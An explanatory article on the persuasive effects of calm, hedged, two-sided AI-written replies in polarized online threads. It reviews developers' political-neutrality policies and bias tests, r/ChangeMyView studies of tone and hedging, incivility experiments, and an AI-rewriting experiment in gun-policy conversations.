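# Persuasive effects of calm, hedged AI-written replies in polarized online threads

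## What a calm, hedged AI reply is and how its effect is measured

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude usually write about politics politely and with qualifications, and they tend to mention the other side. People and automated accounts now post such text as replies in online arguments. Researchers in political science, communication and computer science study whether readers of these replies change their views, move further from the position argued for, or dismiss the reply because they suspect a machine wrote it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week, reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues. That figure covers private chats, and the comments people post elsewhere with an assistant's help are much harder to count.

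### Three parts of one style

Linguists use "register" to mean a way of writing that suits a role or setting, as distinct from the content. The assistant register combines three habits, each of which can occur on its own.

A reply is calm if its wording is free of insult, anger and alarm, whatever position the writer argues. It can still be entirely one-sided and express complete certainty.

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "probably" or "I think". Boosters ("clearly") strengthen a claim, and maximizers ("absolutely") strengthen it as far as possible. Hedges can also be a form of politeness. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) draws on a theory that separates positive from negative politeness. Positive politeness affirms the listener through compliments and interest, while negative politeness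 avoids imposing on the listener through hedging and indirectness. A writer may therefore use "I think" to express real doubt or only to soften a disagreement, and a stranger reading the comment often cannot tell which.

A reply that gives both sides, called a two-sided message, mentions opposing arguments. It is refutational if it answers them and non-refutational if it only lists them.

To distinguish the three, suppose someone posts: "Rent control is a scam. It wrecks every city that tries it, and the people pushing it are liars or idiots." Five replies defend rent control with the same argument.

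| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Heated, plain | Only an idiot would write this. Rent caps stop sudden increases from forcing families out, so children stay in their schools. |
| Heated, hedged | Only an idiot would write this. I think rent caps probably stop sudden increases from forcing families out, so children may stay in their schools. |
| Calm, plain | Rent caps stop sudden increases from forcing families out, so children stay in their schools. |
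| Calm, hedged | I think rent caps probably stop sudden increases from forcing families out, so children may stay in their schools. |
| Both sides | Rent caps discourage some landlords from building. They also stop sudden increases from forcing families out, so children stay in their schools. |

The both-sides reply is also calm and plain, so comparing it with the calm, plain reply shows the effect of mentioning an opposing argument. The both-sides reply is non-refutational, meaning it doesn't rebut that argument. Adding the sentence "Cities can exempt new buildings from the cap" would make it refutational.

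Even in this simple example, changing one feature of a reply also changes others. Adding an insult or a concession makes the reply longer. Hedging changes the claim itself, since a reader who accepts that caps "probably" help has accepted less than one who accepts that they help. In real threads, people also express anger through their choice of words, and a phrase like "greedy landlords" adds an accusation as well as anger. Without instructions about style, an AI assistant would probably write a reply that is calm, hedged and two-sided. An experiment that compares such a reply with an ordinary human comment can show that their effects differ, but not which of these features caused the difference.

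### Where the register comes from

Training partly explains why AI replies tend to be calm and hedged. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers have people compare its candidate answers, then adjust the model toward the kind people prefer. Zhao and Hawkins asked 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) to write feedback on performances such as a piano recital. Evaluators preferred the model's wording to the human's in 66% of trials. The models also relied on hedging and indirectness in situations where human writers built rapport instead. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that some of this softening may come from training models to be "helpful and harmless", though they did not test the cause. Their scenarios did not include political arguments.

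The other part is written policy. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the default behaviors in the first version, which included "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a later version kept the objective point of view, added that models should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and prohibited them from facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". These rules leave the user a good deal of control. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), ChatGPT should be objective by default, but one-sided coverage does not count as bias if the user asked for it.

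Anthropic's policy is similar. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic includes these standards in the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before each conversation on its own app. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits, such as "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". Businesses and programmers who use Claude through its programming interface must follow Anthropic's usage policy but not these political standards, so a person who wants a one-sided reply for a thread can usually get one.

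Both companies test their models against these policies, and the design of the tests matters for predicting what a thread reader will see. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing political sides, and another Claude model grades the answers. The main score, even-handedness, is high when both requests receive answers of similar depth and quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Some of the gain came from fairer handling of requests to convince the user of a position. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

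A model can be even-handed in this sense without writing two-sided messages. If it wrote an equally vigorous one-sided essay for each camp, it would score very well, but a reader who met one of the essays in a thread would see only one side. Anthropic separately scores whether a reply includes opposing views, looking for caveats, words such as "however" and plain statements of the other side. In its 2025 comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score on that measure, 46%, and scored 95% on even-handedness. Many of the prompts asked for an argument or a persuasive essay, as someone looking for a comeback in a thread would.

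OpenAI's test comes closer to the heated post about rent control. It has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without good reason

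The models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted prompts. Emotionally charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones had the largest effect. OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral, so an angry prompt may well get an answer that isn't entirely calm.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. But in a Washington Post study reported by Wulfsohn (2026) in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time, and Claude and Grok also leaned left to varying degrees. The two figures have different denominators, since OpenAI's counts all ChatGPT responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic concedes that no agreed definition of political bias exists and that other measures might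 give quite different results. Tone and political slant are separate, so a calm, hedged reply in a thread can still be slanted.

### Who is in a thread

A thread begins with a post, and the person who wrote it is the original poster. Others reply to the post or to each other, so the discussion branches. A third group reads without writing anything.

The best-studied example is r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain it and invite counterarguments. Posters answer a comment that changes their view with a delta (the Greek letter Δ) and a short explanation of what changed. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 and found an average of 54 replies in each. The forum's conditions favor persuasion because posters accept that they may be wrong, must give their reasons in at least 500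 characters and must talk to their challengers, and moderators enforce the rules. The person who wrote the rent-control post above had not agreed to these conditions.

Silent readers are probably the largest audience and the one researchers know least about. About 70,000 accounts took part in the 18,363 discussions that Tan and colleagues used to build their models. The forum had over 211,000 subscribers, and anyone could read without subscribing. Researchers can learn little about these people from deltas. Other users can award them too, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from original posters. To study silent readers, researchers mostly recruit people for a survey, show them a text and ask for their opinion. This lets researchers control who reads what, but it removes the context of the thread. Participants did not choose the topic, have no reputation to defend and see no other comments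 unless the researchers add some.

### Disagreement and dislike

A thread can be polarized in two senses. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions, for example between those who would cap rents and those who would abolish every cap. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

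A reply can change readers' views on an issue without changing their warmth toward the other side, or the reverse. For example, an opponent of rent control might rate her support for it at 20 out of 100 and her warmth toward its supporters at 25. After reading the calm reply, she might still rate her support at 20 but her warmth at 35. A study that measured only support for rent control would show no effect. The heated reply might instead persuade her that caps help families while confirming her view that their defenders are unpleasant. Claims that AI replies "reduce polarization" therefore depend on whether researchers measured support for the policy or warmth toward its supporters.

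### Three measures of a change of view

The percentage-point shift is the difference in average agreement, on a 0–100 scale, between people who got the persuasive message and a control group. Suppose 1,000 people are randomly assigned to read the calm, plain reply and another 1,000 to read something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement with the statement "Cities should cap yearly rent increases". If the readers of the reply average 46 and the control group 42, the shift is 4 points. The control group is needed because opinions also move for other reasons, such as a news story that week. If the readers of the reply averaged 39 instead, the shift would be −3, which is backfire, a change of view away from the position argued for. A 4-point shift could mean that everyone moved by 4 points or that one person in ten moved by 40, so it does not mean that 4% of people changed their minds.

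Comparing two styles takes far more people than showing that a message works at all. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two groups of 1,000 has a standard error of √(30²/1,000 + 30²/1,000), or about 1.3 points, and a 95% margin of error of about ±2.6 points. The calm reply's 4-point shift is larger than that margin. But if the heated reply produces a 2-point shift, the 2-point gap between the replies is within the margin, so the experiment can't show whether tone mattered. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, or about 4,000 for each version. A study that finds "no difference" between two styles may therefore just have been too small to detect one.

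Studies of live threads often use the share of comments that earn a delta. If an account posts 200 comments and 18 of them earn deltas, its share is 9%. If ordinary users earn 30 deltas with 1,000 comments, theirs is 3%. This share can be much lower than the share of threads in which the original poster's view changed. Suppose 100 threads have 54 replies each, and the original poster awards deltas in 10 of them, with an average of 1.5 deltas in each of those 10. Tan and colleagues found that average in threads with at least one delta. The poster's view changed in 10% of threads, but only 15 of the 5,400 replies, about 0.3%, earned a delta.

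A delta is a yes-or-no signal from one person who chose to respond, and it does not show how much that person's view changed or whether the change lasted. Tan and colleagues also found that timing matters. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to arrive were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, and early arrival still helped when they looked only at first-time participants. An automated account that replies within minutes could therefore do well partly because it is early.

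Researchers use the odds ratio to relate features of a text to an outcome. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 9% share gives odds of 0.09/0.91, about 0.099, and a 3% share gives 0.03/0.97, about 0.031. The odds ratio is about 3.2, close to the plain ratio of 3 because deltas are rare. The two ratios differ more for common events. Going from 40% to 60% multiplies the probability by 1.5 but the odds by 2.25, so newspaper accounts that describe this odds ratio as "more than twice as likely" are wrong.

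For a feature that comes in amounts, such as the number of hedges, the odds ratio applies to each additional unit. If each extra hedge has an odds ratio of 0.9 and a comment without hedges has a 10% chance of a delta (odds of 0.111), three hedges lower the odds to 0.111 × 0.9³ = 0.081, or a chance of about 7.5%. In data from existing threads, this ratio describes an association, because people who hedge may also know less about the subject or choose harder posts to answer. Tan and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing pairs of similar replies to the same post, one successful and one not, but they still made no causal claims. A difference in deltas can be attributed to the wording only if an experimenter randomly assigns the versions of the rent-control reply to posts.

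## How a calm tone changes the force of an argument

The heated, plain reply about rent control is the calm, plain one with an insult in front: "Only an idiot would write this." According to the usual explanation, the insult might weaken the argument because the original poster feels personally attacked and gets angry. Agreeing would now mean accepting, in front of everyone in the thread, that she wrote something idiotic. So she looks for counterarguments or decides that a person who talks like that isn't worth listening to, and either way she gives little thought to the point about children staying in their schools. The calm reply doesn't put her on the defensive, so she has attention left for the argument.

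This explanation fits the original poster better than it fits silent readers. The insult isn't aimed at readers with no firm view on rents, and supporters of rent control may enjoy it. Attention also helps only a good argument, since a reader who thinks calmly about a weak one may notice its flaws.

On a rival account, anger makes an argument more persuasive. A person who loses her temper over evictions seems to mean what she says, perhaps because she has been evicted herself, while a calm reply could come from someone with no stake in the issue. Heated comments also stand out among dozens of replies. If so, a calm reply gets less attention and seems less sincere.

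The nearest thing to direct evidence for the rival account comes from two experiments by Vargiu et al. (2024). Participants gave their opinion on a controversial political issue, received persuasive information in civil or uncivil wording, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers expected incivility to weaken the message, but it did not necessarily do so. Uncivil messages worked better on people with darker personality traits (the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) in both experiments, and on people with stronger populist attitudes in the second. These results fit the idea that anger signals sincerity, but they don't establish it, because some readers may simply like seeing opponents insulted. They also suggest that both accounts could be true, but of different readers.

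### Calm words and emotions in r/ChangeMyView

Tan and colleagues measured calmness by averaging existing ratings of "arousal", the intensity of emotion a word carries, over all the content words in a reply. The ratings run from calm words such as "librarian" to exciting ones such as "terrorism". In their 3,456 pairs of similar replies to the same post, the successful replies used calmer words. Longer replies earn more deltas, so they also cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, and the difference in calmness remained. The successful replies were already calmer in their first quarter.

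Original posters whose views changed had also written less intense posts, so calm threads might contain more persuadable people. Comparing replies to the same post rules out that explanation. However, word scores reflect the subject as well as the writer's temper, so a patient explanation of terrorism counts as more excited than a sneer in dull words. The forum's moderators also enforce civility, so the data contain few replies as rude as the heated one about rent control. Calmness predicted success less well than how far a reply's vocabulary differed from the original post's, and style features as a group lost much of their predictive power once the replies were the same length.

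Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, looked for particular emotions in the same data, using 11,567 comments, about half of which had earned a delta. They trained language models on people's short descriptions of events in their lives ("I felt fear when ..."), with the emotion words hidden, and used the models to estimate the probability that each comment expressed a given emotion. They then related these probabilities to whether the comment had earned a delta.

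| Emotion | Share of comments in which the models detected it | Odds ratio for a delta | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt or shame | 5.5% | 0.640 | 0.006 |
| Disgust | 44.2% | 0.751 | below 0.001 |
| Anger | 55.9% | 0.928 | 0.377 |
| Fear | 7.1% | 1.307 | 0.035 |
| Pride | 5.3% | 1.365 | 0.042 |
| Relief | 2.2% | 1.749 | 0.007 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if no real association existed. Each odds ratio compares a comment that the models score as certain to lack the emotion with one they score as certain to express it. If a comment without the emotion has a 50% chance of a delta, the odds ratios imply a chance of about 43% for a comment expressing disgust, 39% for guilt or shame, and 57% for fear. Most comments fall between the two extremes, so typical differences are smaller.

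Anger had no significant relation to deltas, although the usual explanation is mostly about anger. This may be because the models applied the label too broadly. They detected anger in more than half the comments on a forum that moderators keep civil, so they probably counted a good deal of ordinary disagreement as anger. Quensel and colleagues read examples and judged that what the models labeled anger and disgust looked more like indignation.

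From that reading, Quensel and colleagues proposed distinguishing emotional attacks from emotional appeals. In an attack, the writer aims indignation or blame at another participant or at the topic. One comment that earned no delta told the poster "that thinking is very dumb", and the models detected guilt or shame and disgust in it. In an appeal, the writer presents fear or sadness as a concern that anyone might share. Someone arguing against gambling, for instance, listed bankruptcy, jail and suicide among the consequences of addiction. Quensel and colleagues suggest that appeals persuade, while attacks, which are far more common, hinder persuasion.

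A calm AI reply avoids insults, which are associated with fewer deltas, but it may also leave out expressions of fear, which are associated with more. In the rent-control thread, a calm assistant would avoid an attack like "Only an idiot would write this," but it might also avoid an appeal like "A family on my street had a month to find a new home, and their children were terrified."

The distinction is a hypothesis that Quensel and colleagues drew from reading examples, and the statistical evidence for it is weak. One of their examples of fear, a long account of armed police searching the writer's home after the Boston marathon bombing, earned no delta. They tested twelve features one at a time. A common correction for twelve tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, and disgust is the only emotion that meets it, though hedges, covered in the next section, do too.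 Their best model, which combined emotions with storytelling and hedging, explained only about 1.4% of the variation in deltas.

These results are all correlational. Someone who opens with contempt may also put less work into the argument, and someone who writes about fear may have relevant experience that would persuade in any tone.

Quensel and colleagues ran the same analysis on 5,300 short arguments from debate events. Crowd workers had rated each argument by whether they would recommend it for a speech. Disgust and guilt were again associated with weaker arguments, and fear with stronger ones. Anger had no significant relation to deltas, but it was associated with slightly lower ratings for the debate arguments. Readers may therefore rate an angry argument lower when asked to judge its quality, even if anger makes little difference to whether it changes their minds.

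### What incivility does to the speaker and to the view

Experiments that assign tone at random separate its effects from the traits of people who choose to be rude, and they give good support to the early steps of the usual explanation. Gervais (2015), in *Incivility Online*, varied the posts in a discussion forum and found that uncivil posts from the other side caused anger and aversion, which made people less satisfied with the discussion. PsyPost's *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* reports three experiments in which a total of 356 participants read political discussions. People who saw a speaker as uncivil and unpleasant also tended to find that speaker's reasoning less logical, even when the arguments were strong. The "backfire" in the headline is this loss of credibility. The experiments measured how rational the speakers seemed, so they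 don't show whether anyone changed position.

Incivility also affects who takes part in a discussion. In *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions*, participants used an app with a social media feed in which GPT-4 played the other users, in a more or a less uncivil version. People with the more uncivil feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts, but they wrote more original posts. An angry thread may therefore lose people who would have answered an argument while prompting others to post their own. The increase in original posts gives the rival account some support, but it doesn't show that people agreed more.

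A civil tone can make an argument seem stronger without changing people's views. Ocean Oculus' *Do polite, informative social media conversations influence policy support?* summarizes an experiment on how politicians talk about climate policy online. When the politicians were civil, people reported learning more, thought better of the politicians and rated the arguments as stronger, but their support for climate policy did not change. Vargiu et al., described above, also found that incivility did not generally reduce persuasion.

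Corrections of false claims give a similar result. In *Do the right thing*, an experiment with 610 participants, corrections on social media reduced misperceptions whether their tone was uncivil, affirming or neutral. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2020) likewise concluded in *You're definitely wrong, maybe* that a correction's style had minimal effect. But a factual error is probably easier to give up than a political position, because readers have usually invested less in it.

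Part of this pattern could come from small samples. Dividing 610 people among three tones leaves about 200 per tone. With the 30-point standard deviation assumed earlier, the margin of error on a difference between two tones would be about ±6 points on a 0–100 scale, which is larger than the total effect of many persuasive messages. An insult changes ratings of the speaker much more, so a study of this size can easily detect that change. The safest reading is that incivility reliably lowers people's opinion of the speaker and the reasoning, while its effect on their own position is small or varies from reader to reader.

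### Receptive wording

Calm wording mostly comes from leaving things out, but Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, studied language that writers add to show they are willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They built an algorithm to identify this language and tested it in several settings. In policy discussions, government executives who were rated as more receptive by the algorithm and their partners were more welcome as teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts at the start of a disagreement received fewer personal attacks later on.

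The Wikipedia result is another correlation, but Yeomans and colleagues also ran an experiment. They turned the algorithm into a "receptiveness recipe" and gave it to writers. Readers saw the writers who followed the recipe as better partners for future collaboration and their messages as more persuasive. Like the higher ratings that civil politicians got for their climate arguments, these are impressions, and people can find one message more persuasive than another without moving any further toward its position.

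A follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, reports that receptive language passes from one party in a disagreement to the other. That matters in a thread because one person's wording can affect the tone of the replies below it.

Politeness doesn't guarantee receptiveness. A reply about rent control can be courteous without acknowledging anything the original poster said. Minson (2023), in *Four steps to help people feel listened to*, describes receptive language as easy to learn, but people do seem to need to be taught it. According to slides on the follow-up research from Harvard Kennedy School, people whom researchers only told to sound more receptive used the wrong cues, turning to politeness and formality instead of engagement. AI assistants may well make the same mistake, since Zhao and Hawkins found their wording indirect.

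Making people less defensive does not necessarily make an argument more persuasive, though the usual explanation assumes it does. Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds* describes a large experiment in which researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and elsewhere had speakers talk to people about immigration, with or without attentive, nonjudgmental listening. Good listening made people less defensive and improved their opinion of the speaker, but it did not make persuasive messages more effective. A personal story did shift people's views, and the shift lasted, regardless of how well the speaker listened.

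Some evidence suggests, however, that reducing readers' anger can help persuade them. Ellwood (2021), in *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger*, describes research in which messages that raised and answered objections to vaccines improved attitudes by making readers less angry. But the content of those messages reduced the anger, and a polite tone alone might not have the same effect.

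### AI-suggested wording in arguments about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested AI wording on people who were arguing with each other. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who did not, to talk by text. In the treated pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant held that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message in every other turn, and offered three rewrites. One restated the partner's point, one affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send a rewrite, edit it or keep the original.

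People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Politer versions made up 40% of those accepted, and the other two kinds made up 30% each. The rewrites covered the same topics as the messages they replaced but contained more positive emotion, acknowledgment and agreement. They also contained more hedges, so the results can't be attributed to politeness alone.

When the assistant had stepped in at least once, the partners of people who had it rated the quality of their conversations about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary conversations did. This rating mostly reflected how far they felt understood and respected. The partners also scored about 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect opponents on gun policy in general and let them make their case. That gain was about 6 points among partners whose conversations included all four rounds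 of suggestions. The people who had the assistant did not report better conversations, but they too became more willing to hear opponents out.

Views on gun policy shifted slightly in all the conversations, and the assistant had no detectable effect on the shift. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and welcomed it, because they wanted to show that AI can improve political conversations without steering people's opinions. They contacted the participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the gains in respect had lasted.

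The experiment found no effect on policy views, but it could have missed a small one. With about 520 people in each group and the 30-point standard deviation used above, a simple comparison would have a margin of about ±3.6 points, though asking the same questions before and after the chat narrows it somewhat. The experiment also tested only whether extra courtesy, added to a private exchange between two strangers, changes minds as a side effect. The assistant reworded people's messages even when they were already polite, and it had no instruction to make their arguments more convincing. The experiment did not compare a calm comment with an insulting one, and there was no audience.

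### Varying the tone of AI text

Whereas Argyle and colleagues changed how people wrote to each other, *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) varied the tone of opinions labeled as AI-generated. In the part on controversial topics, 338 online workers rated their agreement with propositions such as mandatory school uniforms on a scale from 1 to 7. They then read an opinion in favor, in a neutral tone, and rated the proposition again. Finally, they read the same opinion in a randomly assigned tone (neutral, formal, authoritative, casual or humorous) and rated the proposition a third time.

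Tone significantly affected how much agreement changed between the second and third ratings. The change after the humorous version differed significantly from the changes after the neutral, formal and authoritative versions, which did not differ significantly from one another. This null result is relevant to hedging as well as tone, because the versions also differed in how certain they sounded. In one example about forgiving student loans, the neutral version said that forgiveness "can reduce" financial stress, while the authoritative one said that it "will decisively reduce" it.

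Each tone had only 62 to 73 readers, however, so the experiment could detect only large differences. The assigned tone also always followed a neutral reading of the same opinion, which may already have done most of the persuading. None of the five tones was angry or insulting, so the results don't show how a calm reply compares with a heated one.

The participants' comments suggest that average differences between tones might be small because opposite reactions to the same tone can cancel out. Okoso and colleagues analyzed answers from 179 people who had noticed the change of tone. Of these, 88 said it did not affect their decisions and 74 said it did. In the authoritative group, one person thought the AI sounded knowledgeable and another found it arrogant. In the formal group, one person became more confident, while another found the wording vague and grew more skeptical.

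Developers could run larger tests of this kind on live products, because a single line of instructions sets a model's tone. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports such a test on a travel assistant running on GPT-4o. Researchers randomly assigned 282 users to an assistant with an enthusiastic tone, a "neutral expressionless" tone or no instruction about tone, and kept everything else the same. Planning a holiday is very different from arguing about gun control, but the same method would work for political replies.

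*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) used language models in place of human readers. Each simulated reader had an opinion on remote work between −1 (against) and +1 (in favor). Readers at −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6 saw a short post from a friend at +0.6, which said that remote work helps people focus and spares them the commute. An aggressive version added the sentence "Honestly, anyone who thinks otherwise just isn't paying attention." Readers moved toward the friend's opinion by 0.23 on average after the original, neutral post, but by only 0.06 after the aggressive one. The share who moved toward it at all fell from 53% to 27%.

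This is the cleanest comparison of tone in this section because the two posts differ by a single sentence, but it shows how models behave. A simulated reader received labels for its opinion and stubbornness, the post, and the information that the sender was a friend, and it returned a new opinion label. It had no pride to protect and no onlookers in a thread. The simulated reader's interest may have dropped after the insult because the model's training text is full of advice that insults don't persuade, whether or not that advice is true. The researchers repeated each condition 20 times, but repeated answers from a model to the same prompt are not answers from 20 different people, so a significance test on them can't show how human readers vary.

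Results also vary by model. In a broader test by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, simulated readers who saw a post from the opposite side moved further toward their own side in 27% of cases with DeepSeek, 31% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with GPT-4o-mini. At most one of these figures can match the rate among people, and the researchers call the realism of such simulations an open question. Vargiu et al. gave civil and uncivil messages to human readers and did not reliably find the loss of persuasion seen in simulated readers.

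## What hedges do to an argument's persuasiveness

The calm, hedged reply about rent control differs from the calm, plain one only by "I think", "probably" and "may". These words could make the writer seem honest, as someone who has considered that she might be wrong and isn't just defending a side. They could also make her seem unsure, and a reader who already doubts that rent caps work has little reason to listen to someone who seems to share that doubt.

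Researchers have found some evidence that hedges make people less credible and some that they make them more credible, mostly in different settings. Studies of courtroom testimony since the 1970s have generally found that listeners rate witnesses as less credible when they use "powerless" language, a style full of hedges, hesitations and very polite phrases. Because that style mixes hedges with other signs of nervousness, it's hard to say how much of the effect comes from the hedges. In the studies of professionals that Quensel and colleagues review, by contrast, doctors and lawyers use hedges to build rapport and avoid misunderstandings, which adds to their credibility, and academic writers use them to anticipate objections. In informal discussion, a hedge can also show that the writer is open to correction.

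Besides affecting the writer's credibility, hedges make the claim itself milder, which leaves the reader less to accept. Suppose a reader moves some fixed fraction of the distance between her own view and the view a comment expresses. Her support for rent caps is 20 out of 100, the plain reply expresses a view of about 95, and the hedged reply about 70. If she moves 4% of the way toward the plain reply, her support rises by 3 points (4% of 75). The hedged reply is 50 points from her view, so the hedges would have to make the writer 1.5 times as convincing, moving her 6% of the way, to produce the same gain.

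For a silent reader who starts at 60, the unhedged claim is 35 points away and the hedged claim is 10 points away, so the hedged reply would have to be three and a half times as convincing to move the reader as far. A supporter who starts at 80 might even become less sure after reading the hedged reply. Real readers don't follow a formula, and opponents may dismiss a claim that is very far from their own view, which would favor the hedged version. But the calculation shows how a hedge can make a writer more credible and still make the reply less persuasive.

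### Certainty and expertise

The effect of a hedge may depend on who uses it. *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (Karmarkar and Tormala, 2010) reports three experiments in which consumers received persuasive messages from sources who varied in expertise and expressed certainty. Experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, while sources with little expertise were more persuasive when they expressed certainty.

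Karmarkar and Tormala explain this by surprise. People expect experts to be sure and amateurs to be tentative, so a mismatch catches their interest and gets them more involved in the message. The experts' doubts were much smaller than the paper's title suggests. In a 2010 Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the research, Tormala says that experts gained influence by expressing "minor doubts about their own opinion".

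On this account, an anonymous commenter in the rent-control thread would be more persuasive without hedges, since nobody expects a stranger to be an authority. A commenter who says she is a housing economist might be more persuasive if she says "probably". The effect of hedging is harder to predict when a reply looks AI-written. Some readers may treat an AI as an expert, but if they also expect AI text to be full of qualifications, another one won't surprise them.

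Karmarkar and Tormala studied consumer messages, where readers had little to defend. In a political argument, opponents may treat an expert's doubt as a concession ("even she isn't sure"), and the surprise it causes would then hurt the writer's case.

### Hedges and deltas in r/ChangeMyView

The main finding on hedging from the two studies of r/ChangeMyView is that hedges appear more often in comments that change people's views. This is easy to misread, because longer comments contain more of almost everything, including hedges.

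Quensel and colleagues counted hedges by matching each comment against word lists, with rules for words that aren't always hedges. "Pretty" counts as a hedge in "pretty certain" but not in "a pretty cat". They then related six measures of hedging to deltas on the forum and to crowd workers' 0-to-1 ratings of the short debate arguments.

| Measure of hedging | Forum: odds ratio for a delta | p-value | Debate: change in rating | p-value |
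|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hedges, whole text | 1.030 | below 0.001 | −0.011 | below 0.001 |
| Number, first sentence | 1.018 | 0.358 | −0.029 | below 0.001 |
| Number, last sentence | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.001 | 0.894 |
| Hedges as a share of words, whole text | 0.124 | 0.018 | −0.296 | below 0.001 |
| Share, first sentence | 1.235 | 0.565 | −0.160 | below 0.001 |
| Share, last sentence | 0.579 | 0.174 | −0.159 | 0.026 |

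Each extra hedge in a forum comment multiplies the odds of a delta by 1.030, so ten more hedges multiply them by about 1.34. That would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. Most comments in a live thread fail, and for a comment with a 3% chance, the same ten hedges would raise it to about 4%.

In the debate arguments, each extra hedge lowers the rating by 0.011, which is less than a fifth of one person's vote, since 15 to 17 people rated each argument. Quensel and colleagues conclude that hedging strengthens arguments when the goal is to persuade a particular person and weakens them when people judge an argument's general quality.

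A comment's odds of earning a delta fall as hedges make up a larger share of its words. The odds ratio of 0.124 suggests a very large effect because it compares a comment with no hedges to one made up entirely of hedges. More realistically, increasing the number of hedges in a 200-word comment from 4 to 14 without changing its length raises their share from 2% to 7%. This multiplies the odds of a delta by 0.124⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.90, so a 50% chance becomes about 47%. The other measure gives a seven-point increase for the same ten hedges.

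Length is the likely reason. Debate arguments could have at most 36 words, so those with more hedges almost always had a larger share of them too, and the two measures agree. Forum comments vary from a few sentences to several pages. Longer comments have more hedges because they have more words, and they also earn more deltas. Quensel and colleagues didn't include length in their regression, so the number of hedges probably partly reflects length.

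The share is also an imperfect test. Its forum result (p = 0.018) doesn't meet the significance threshold, which is about 0.008 after correction for six tests. A regression that includes both the number of hedges and the number of words would be a better test.

Tan and colleagues come closer to that test by comparing pairs of similar replies. Successful replies contained significantly more hedges, but the share of hedges did not distinguish successful from unsuccessful replies. When they cut both replies in a pair to the same length, the difference in the number of hedges was no longer significant. They warn that this doesn't prove the original difference false, because cutting a reply also removes some of its content, and writers may put their caveats at the end. The differences in links to sources and calmness of wording remained significant after the cut.

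Because the two studies share their data, the later result can't confirm the earlier one, and both are correlational.

The number of hedges explains only about 1.1% of the variation in deltas. That is more than any other single feature Quensel and colleagues tested, and most of the 1.4% that their best model explains. If hedge counts largely reflect length, then most of the model's predictive power also comes from length.

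Some words on the lists don't soften anything. In one comment that won a delta, about the value of sports, the software marked "I don't know where I'd be without these sports" as a hedge, though the writer is expressing gratitude, not doubt. It also marked "should" twice in an argument against mandatory flu vaccines, including in a claim about the writer's right to decide. Counting "should" this way means that even a firm claim such as "Cities should cap rents" contains a hedge. Such errors tend to hide a real effect, so a weak overall relation doesn't rule out a stronger one for phrases such as "I might be wrong".

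The original poster's certainty may matter more than the replier's. Tan and colleagues found that posters who resisted persuasion used more decisive words, such as "certain", "ever" and "nothing". The rent-control poster, who wrote that caps wreck "every city", sounds like one of these posters. But wording predicted poorly who would change their mind. Tan and colleagues' predictions scored 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5, and people shown pairs of posts did no better than chance.

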